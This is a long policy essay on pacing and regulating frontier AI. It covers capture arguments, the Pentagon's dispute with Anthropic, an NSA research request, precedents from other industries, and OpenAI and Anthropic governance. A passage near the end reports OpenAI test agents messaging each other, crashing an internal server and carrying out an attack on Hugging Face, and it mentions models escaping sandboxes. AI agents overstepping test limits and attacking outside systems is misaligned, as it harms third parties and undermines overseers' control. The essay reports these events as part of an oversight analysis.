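Sacks is right that the cost in the first row could ruin the smallest company, but the second row counts against his theory. The wait costs the largest company a hundred times as much as the paperwork. If the company only wanted a cheap way to keep out competitors, it would ask for audits without a speed limit, but Amodei asks for both.

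That doesn't fully clear Anthropic of the charge. A leading company might give up 2% of its revenue for a rule that stops others from catching up. A waiting period may not stop them, since a company that is behind can keep working with its older models while the leader waits. But a strict cap on training could keep the companies in their current order.

Sacks's point about custom models is stronger. If assessing a model costs $2 million, a company with three frontier models pays $6 million. A software firm that adapts someone else's model for 200 customers would pay $400 million if the law counted each version as a new model. The obvious remedy is to assess the original model once and reassess only versions that gain dangerous abilities.

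### Exemptions by computing power or size

Amodei says that his rules should apply only at or near the frontier, so their reach depends on how a law defines the frontier. In October Sacks attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic that set the threshold at 10^25 training operations. That is about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". But he also said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

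Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would exempt most of this year's Claude models, judging by Sam McCandlish's figures. But a threshold low enough to cover Claude will also cover startups as training gets cheaper.

It would be better to exempt small companies. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under such a rule, the smallest company in the example above would pay nothing. A company whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would suddenly owe the full $10 million, but legislators could phase the duties in. They would also need to count the revenue of parent companies, or a large company could do its riskiest training in a small subsidiary.

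Size is a poor guide to danger, however. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates usually reply that small models carry risks too, especially when anyone can download and customise them. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't take back published weights, and users can train away the safeguards. It therefore seems reasonable to spare small companies the waiting period and the embedded evaluators but to test any highly capable model before its developer publishes the weights. The government could pay for the test, which would remove the fixed cost Sacks objects to.

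Sacks also has interests here. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group plainly hostile to him, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, because companies and investors often make them when a rule would cost them money. Sacks's interests don't make his arithmetic wrong, but startup shareholders have as much reason to oppose a rule as large companies may have to support it.

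### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best evidence for the other side of the argument is the government's own conduct. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

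Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to recount what happened next. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

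Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

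Explaining the majority's reasoning, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). An army can't easily rely on a tool whose maker may change what it will do. Elected governments also have a better claim than a company to decide how to fight a war, and the Pentagon is free to buy from someone else. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day Hegseth's deadline expired.

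But refusing to buy from a company is much milder than telling thousands of contractors to avoid it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

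The case matters for pacing mostly because an agency can use its discretion faster than courts can review it. The appeals court ruled 206 days after Hegseth's declaration, when the 180-day period for removing Claude had already ended. An agency with the power to stop training could do far more damage to a company in that time, and a court that later ruled for the company could not restore its position among competitors.

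### The NSA's request

In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted a small team that coordinated closely with it to do any further work.

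*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused.

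OpenAI and Anthropic responded with a joint statement on 5 December. They said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but they did not announce a pause. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

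If the reports are right, this was the most precise slowdown any government had requested. It covered only one dangerous line of research and required no legislation. VandeHei calls it "smart, proactive thinking". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser disagrees with slowing the research because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. A weakness that endangers American banks can help it read foreign messages, and under the reported arrangement the agency would learn of new weaknesses before almost anyone else. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a flaw in a standard for generating random numbers, and the government's standards body later withdrew the standard.

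VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The reviews are officially voluntary, but a company deciding whether to refuse one would surely remember what happened to Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon. Outsiders also couldn't tell if officials slowed one company's model for good reasons and another's for bad ones.

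### Civilian limits and military acceleration

Some people who take the risks of AI seriously oppose regulation because they expect governments to restrain the wrong projects. They argue that officials have little reason to prevent a catastrophe, since most of the harm would fall outside their own country and perhaps after the next election, but have strong reasons to want better weapons and surveillance. They conclude that a government given control of AI will hold back medical and commercial uses while it races other governments to build military ones.

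Nuclear technology is the usual example. Governments regulated civilian reactors so heavily that the industry stagnated in many countries, while they built enough bombs to destroy civilisation. Something similar could happen with AI. The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and Trump's answer to the calls for a slowdown in September was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports.

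Governments would have built nuclear bombs whether or not they regulated power stations, so the nuclear example is weaker evidence than it seems. Limits on civilian AI would speed up military AI only if they led resources or technology to move from one to the other. Engineers and chips could leave the companies for exempt government projects, or the state could take over the companies' best models while the public waited.

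The Pentagon currently buys its most capable models from the same few companies that serve everyone else, so a limit on training would slow the military too unless Congress wrote in an exemption. The critics would be right about a bill that imposed a 75-day wait on Anthropic's commercial research but not on a classified project using the same model.

The argument about short-sighted officials also applies to companies, whose shareholders bear little of the harm from a catastrophe. Supporters of regulation can accept that governments often regulate badly and still think an unregulated race is worse. Whether this persuades people depends on how likely they think disaster is. Someone who puts the chance at 80% will accept a clumsy or even partly captured regulator, but a person who thinks it is 5% may fear the regulator more.

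### Licences and political favour

Officials with the power to approve training runs could also use it to choose which companies succeed. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so an official could give a favoured company the lead by taking six extra weeks over a rival's application. Elon Musk gave about $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the main pro-Trump super PAC in 2025. These gifts don't show that either man received a favour. But if the president controlled the licensing agency, competitors would have reason to suspect favouritism after every decision and to make gifts of their own.

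Economists call it rent extraction when politicians threaten an industry with harmful rules and then collect support in return for not imposing them. A licensing system could involve both rent extraction and the process in Stigler's theory, in which companies use the state for their own benefit.

Ball adds that groups other than AI companies would also try to influence a central regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, all of whom have organised lobbies. They might press the agency to slow models that compete with them, whatever the risk of catastrophe. People who want AI slowed on any grounds may not mind, but an agency that spends its time on these disputes will have less time for dangerous training runs.

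### Safeguards against both dangers

Wei and colleagues recommend countering industry capture with more technical staff in government, independent funding for academics and auditors, stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after they leave, and earlier access to drafts for groups outside the industry. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure rules would be enough, and many thought the influence of status and friendship was nearly impossible to prevent by law.

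The disputes of 2026 suggest fairly specific protections against misuse by the state. The agency that licenses models should not also buy them or use them for spying. It should have to give a company notice and written reasons, and it should publish how many models it has delayed, even if the details stay secret. The limits it sets should also cover government projects.

These two sets of protections can conflict. A right of appeal protects a company from a vindictive official, but it also lets a rich company delay a deserved order. To balance them, an order could take effect immediately and lapse after 30 days unless a judge extended it. A company then could not finish a dangerous training run while its lawyers argued, and a malicious order would delay a company by a month at most, provided that the agency needed new evidence to issue another.

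Better evidence about motives may arrive in 2027. While Anthropic leads the field, its support for pacing is consistent with capture, because a general slowdown could protect its lead. If Anthropic still asks for strict limits after a rival overtakes it, the charge will be much harder to believe. Congress could test the administration's motives by requiring the NSA to give the congressional intelligence committees a list of every model that officials rejected or delayed, with the reasons. If companies out of favour waited longer for approval of models that posed no greater risk, that would be a strong argument for keeping licensing power away from the White House.

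## What self-regulation and outside regulation did in other industries

Other industries have tried most of the arrangements now proposed for AI: a voluntary pause, peer inspection, a code of conduct, certification by a company's own staff, and outside supervisors based inside the firm. Five cases are too few to prove much, and people remember disasters better than quiet successes. But each arrangement came under real pressure, which most AI safety commitments have not yet faced for long.

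### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally make a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* recounts that the National Academy of Sciences asked the biochemist Paul Berg to lead a study group. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

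Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions that matched the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, took over setting the rules and issued guidelines similar to what the scientists had agreed.

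Nobody had legal power to enforce the pause. But biologists gained from an experiment mainly by publishing it, so they had little reason to break the pause secretly, and anyone who broke it openly would have had to face the colleagues who reviewed papers and grant applications. After 1976, a laboratory that ignored the guidelines could also lose its NIH money.

These scientists faced very little commercial pressure. By pausing, they risked losing credit for a discovery but not market share, and they had plenty of other experiments to do. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech only in 1976, after the moratorium ended. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model without publishing its training methods, so it could break a pause secretly.

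Asilomar is a better precedent for how to design a pause. Amodei complained that nobody could say what to do with the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Berg's group had asked scientists to halt particular experiments until a conference had assessed their hazards. It is unclear whether the moratorium prevented any harm. The feared epidemics never came, even after NIH relaxed its rules, and James Watson, who had also signed the group's letter, later regretted the whole exercise.

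### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979, on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Carter. The utilities help develop INPO's standards and lend it engineers, who help its staff inspect other companies' plants.

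*Nuclear Regulation* (1991), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, notes that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. Instead, INPO pressures them by giving each plant a confidential grade that affects what the owner pays for insurance. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO takes the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new executives or even a shutdown, according to slides from the think tank CSIS. When some members challenged INPO during its first five years, the industry gave it more authority.

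INPO also has the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants and can fine their owners. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignored INPO therefore risked a shutdown as well as a bad grade.

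The utilities also had a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute. The maximum is currently more than $150 million per reactor. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry founded INPO so quickly. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the motive more broadly, saying that any one utility's actions affect them all.

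The political scientist Joseph Rees, in a book about INPO, judged the organisation highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The United States has had no reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island since, although the NRC also tightened its rules and deserves some of the credit. Both organisations have also missed serious problems, including one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

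INPO is perhaps the most attractive model for AI because AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and an accident at one hurts the rest. But most utilities in INPO's early years sold electricity in their own territories at prices the state approved, so they lost nothing by helping another utility and could often pass the cost of safety on to customers. If Anthropic taught OpenAI everything it knew about running agents safely, it would be helping its closest competitor. The technology also differs. INPO checks how well people run existing plants, and it has never had to decide whether they should build one twice as powerful every few months.

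Government oversight needs protecting as well. In 2017 the nuclear industry proposed that the NRC replace its engineering inspections with companies' self-assessments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017). When a commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any new body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reports.

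### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with much less to back it up. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans' opinion of the whole industry fell, with the share holding an unfavourable view rising from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who has studied environmental codes, finds that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public or government distrusts. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care and required every member to join.

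The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Members had to set up a process for reducing waste, for example, but chose their own targets. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider checked the results. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox were writing.

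King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which American factories report their emissions, to follow 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those firms were in the programme, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity because some are far more dangerous than others. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in each year and each branch of the industry, then scored every facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They averaged these scores for each firm and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

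Members polluted more than similar firms when the programme began, and joining did not make them improve faster. In the main comparison they improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics. King and Lenox are therefore wary of saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did no good. They add that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look more polluting than they were.

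The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A trade association could have truthfully cited that figure as evidence for its programme, even though members improved no faster after 1990 than before.

King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. A dirty company gains the most from a badge that makes it look like its cleaner competitors, and if nobody checks, it can keep the badge without doing the work. Antitrust law made the problem worse by limiting how severely a trade association could punish its members.

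The study measured only emissions, but the codes also covered areas such as process safety and emergency response. King and Lenox accept that members may have made more progress in those areas, and suggest that later research look at worker accidents and unexpected releases. Companies would have more reason to follow a code on accidents than one on emissions, because an explosion can destroy their own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm people downwind.

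Like early Responsible Care, the White House accord has no penalties, but it does require outside auditors. The chemical industry took more than ten years to add mandatory compliance and auditing to its programme, a change the trade magazine Chemical Processing has praised.

### Delegated certification at Boeing

No airliner can enter service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that it meets the safety rules. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so the law allows it to delegate much of the work to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" were paid by Boeing while acting on the FAA's behalf.

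Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and the FAA in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

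The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

Delegation did the most damage by keeping safety information from the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Investigators identified four authorized representatives who knew about the test but found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 a representative went along with a plan to present MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and pilot training.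 In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the change agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Not all of this broke FAA rules, since representatives often had no duty to pass on what they knew. They also had reasons to keep quiet. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they felt "undue pressure". FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing when their own engineers objected to a design.

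But American airlines had an excellent safety record under delegation, with one passenger death in tens of millions of flights from 2010 to 2018. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and should be improved, not replaced. Both inquiries can be right. A manufacturer's engineers can probably be trusted to check a familiar part against a familiar standard, but MCAS was new, and Boeing had a commercial reason to make it seem ordinary. Most of what matters about a frontier AI model is also new, without a familiar standard to check it against.

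The closest equivalent in AI is the internal team that each signatory of the White House accord has promised to set up. Its members will depend on the company for their careers. Embedded evaluators are an improvement because they work for somebody else. But like Boeing's representatives, they have no general duty to tell the government if they learn something alarming.

The FAA's penalties were also too small to change much. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 enforcement cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits over roughly the period of the violations exceeded $80 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million for breaking a safety framework would deter a leading AI company even less. Boeing could not ignore the grounding of the aircraft, but the FAA ordered it only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and others had already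 grounded the plane.

### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The supervisors have far more power than METR, because banks must give them whatever information they request and the Federal Reserve can punish a bank that breaks the rules. But before the 2008 financial crisis, that power did not help as much as it should have.

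In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank had missed the danger. Beim could question anyone, on condition that the findings stayed secret. According to ProPublica, his 27-page report, based on dozens of interviews, found that examiners had often noticed the risks building up, but their meetings ended without a decision to act. Examiners were afraid of contradicting their bosses, and layers of review weakened their findings. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused.

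Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts and rewarding them for disagreeing. The New York Fed did hire more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it placed inside Goldman Sachs in autumn 2011 and fired seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life made public in 2014.

Many of the recordings concern a deal from January 2012. Goldman agreed, for a fee of about $40 million, to hold some shares for the Spanish bank Banco Santander, which made Santander's finances look stronger than they were. The head of the Fed's team at Goldman thought the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require the Fed's approval. A Goldman executive said at a meeting that it didn't, and the supervisors moved on. Afterwards one of them worried that they had pushed too hard and that Goldman might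 tell them less in future.

In another recording, Segarra's boss spends much of a 40-minute meeting trying to make her drop her finding that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. She refused and lost her job the following week. The New York Fed says it fired her for poor performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on whether she was right.

The tapes cover one team and were recorded by an employee in dispute with her managers, so they would be weak evidence on their own. But Beim had found much the same thing across the institution two years before she arrived. The publicity had some effect. Goldman changed its conflicts policy, and the Federal Reserve began a review of whether senior officials were hearing examiners' views, as ProPublica later reported.

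Karpf objected to Amodei's comparison, arguing that bank supervisors matter only because the government backs them with penalties. The New York Fed had those penalties but hesitated to use them, partly because examiners wanted to get along with people they saw every day. For that reason, it tries to move examiners every few years. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* is more pessimistic, arguing that Beim mistook capture for a management problem and expected regulators to foresee too much.

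The supervisors also faced a legal problem. They disliked the Santander deal, but no clear rule forbade it, and the New York Fed's general counsel did not want them to claim powers they lacked. An evaluator at an AI company who thinks a training run is reckless, but can't point to a rule against it, would be in the same position. The Federal Reserve has been firmer when it had a test with fixed consequences. In 2014, for instance, it stopped Citigroup from paying more to shareholders after the annual stress tests.

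### Conditions for success

The table sets frontier AI beside the five precedents.

| Case | Commercial rivalry | Outside power to punish | Who did the checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA moratorium | Very little | None at first, then loss of NIH grants | Other scientists, mostly through published work | Everyone complied |
| INPO | Little | The NRC could fine an owner or close a plant | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Plants probably became safer |
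| Responsible Care, 1990s | Strong | None within the programme | Each company checked itself | Members cut pollution no faster than others |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Strong | The FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft | Mostly Boeing's employees | Two crashes |
| Bank supervisors | Strong | The Federal Reserve could penalise banks | Government employees inside the bank | Supervisors saw risks but often did not act |
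| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Very strong | Small fines in California; withdrawal of a model in the EU | Company staff, and evaluators whom the company admits | Too early to say |

Commercial rivalry distinguishes the failures from the successes. The two arrangements that worked best were the only two in which nobody stood to lose much business by being careful, and AI companies are further from meeting that condition than any of the others. Legal power to punish does not distinguish them, because the FAA and the Federal Reserve both had plenty of it and still failed. With only five cases, the link to rivalry could be a coincidence, but it fits what the race model predicts. It is also a reason to prefer a law that slows every company at once, since such a law removes some of the advantage of being careless.

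King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people who know what is happening inside a company but do not depend on it. AI companies now meet about half of this condition. METR's team at Anthropic is well informed and can publish what it finds, subject to redactions, so the public will learn more from it than from INPO's confidential grades. But METR can't punish anyone, and the authorities that can punish companies lack its access. Congress could require evaluators to report serious dangers to an agency with the power to stop a training run, a duty that Boeing's representatives did not have.

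Utilities cared about one another's safety mainly because an accident at one would hurt the others, and AI companies barely share that risk. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face embarrassed the whole industry, but it did not cost Anthropic or Google anything like a Price-Anderson payment. Congress could create a similar pool for AI, in which every frontier company would pay towards damage that exceeded the insurance of the company responsible. Each would then have a financial reason to want its rivals inspected. But the Price-Anderson Act also caps the nuclear industry's total payments, and an AI law that copied the cap would weaken the liability that Amodei and Sacks both want to keep.

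## Boards, trusts and safety committees inside AI companies

No American AI law yet lets an agency stop a training run, so a company's directors have the clearest legal right to stop one. A board can refuse to fund a training run, forbid a release or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both created unusual governance bodies so that investors would not make the final decisions on safety. OpenAI's board used the strongest of its powers in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned to the job within days.

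### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's business was then a subsidiary of a charity. The charity's directors chose their own successors and owed their duty to its mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. Investors in the subsidiary had no vote on the charity's board, and OpenAI had warned them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

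On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Greg Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave almost no details. Their legal power to do this was never seriously in doubt, and a law firm that investigated for the next board concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their discretion.

The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman lost control of OpenAI within days. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his removal put the deal at risk. Investors pressed for his return, and some looked into suing, although they had few rights to enforce. Then Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four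 directors (Fortune, 2026).

Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. Microsoft already licensed OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so the staff could have continued much the same work there. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". The directors could have kept their legal authority over OpenAI, but it would have had almost no staff. Late on Tuesday they agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four left the board.

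Altman's dismissal was an imperfect test of whether a board can veto decisions on safety grounds. The law firm found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, safety was at least part of the background. The directors also handled the dismissal badly, asking employees to give up a popular leader and perhaps a great deal of money without telling them why. A board that published its evidence and asked to delay one model by six weeks might have kept most of its staff.

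### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, which alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. It holds shares worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that have criticised the restructuring.

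On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, instead of balancing it against stockholders' financial interests as they usually do. On paper, a director who voted to release a dangerous model because a delay would hurt revenue would therefore be breaking the company's charter. But OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions.

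The charity also kept OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. This would be more drastic than any pause OpenAI has made. The original text suggested that the promise might apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The restructuring agreements require the company to adopt the charter containing this promise. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether it still intends to keep the promise and how it has prepared to do so.

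State attorneys general could already enforce a charity's purpose in 2023, but those of California and Delaware can now also hold OpenAI to specific written commitments. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that the attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance. That may matter soon, because OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or earlier. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure kept it from getting a good price for its shares.

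### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation controls models most directly through its Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman set up the committee under his own leadership, weeks after dismantling the company's previous safety team. That September Altman left, and it became an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder lists the other members at the time as Adam D'Angelo, the only director who had voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

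Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of employees advises on whether a model has adequate safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the decision, which the board can reverse. The 2025 agreements went further by giving the safety committee a contractual right of approval. The committee can demand more safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's rules would allow it.

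Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is the clearest public record of a board-level safety body holding up a frontier model. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. Those details matter because a two-day wait for a missing test result would be a much weaker example than a month's delay to a flagship model.

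The committee is also less independent than its powers suggest. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. OpenAI had until late October to name a second such director. It had meanwhile added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Directors who sit on both boards have to supervise themselves. A majority of the Foundation's board could presumably replace the committee's members.

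Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, and OpenAI runs so many agents that its own security team took weeks to document the Medicare breach. The nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety, but Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

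The Hugging Face attack was the kind of event such a committee should help prevent. OpenAI employees had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the attack followed.

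It is not known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. The committee's explicit power to halt releases would not have applied, because the company was testing an unreleased model. Its general oversight extends to development, but the contract that defines its approval right is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it could have stopped the test. The committee would be much more useful for setting the pace of development if OpenAI confirmed that the committee could halt training and internal use, and required staff to tell the committee within a day or so when a model escapes a sandbox.

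### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has broader power than OpenAI's committee, but that power takes longer to have an effect. The trust can't veto a model, but it elects and removes four of the company's seven directors, who can then tell the chief executive what to do.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced the trust in 2023 and describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the original five, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. The company must notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees can then object or press their directors, but the notice does not let them block the action themselves. Anthropic wrote that it expected the trust to focus on extreme events and long-range issues, not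 everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

If the trustees believed that the next training run was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, or replace them. Those four could then outvote the other three directors and order a halt, and if the chief executive refused, they could dismiss him. Dismissing him would closely resemble what OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

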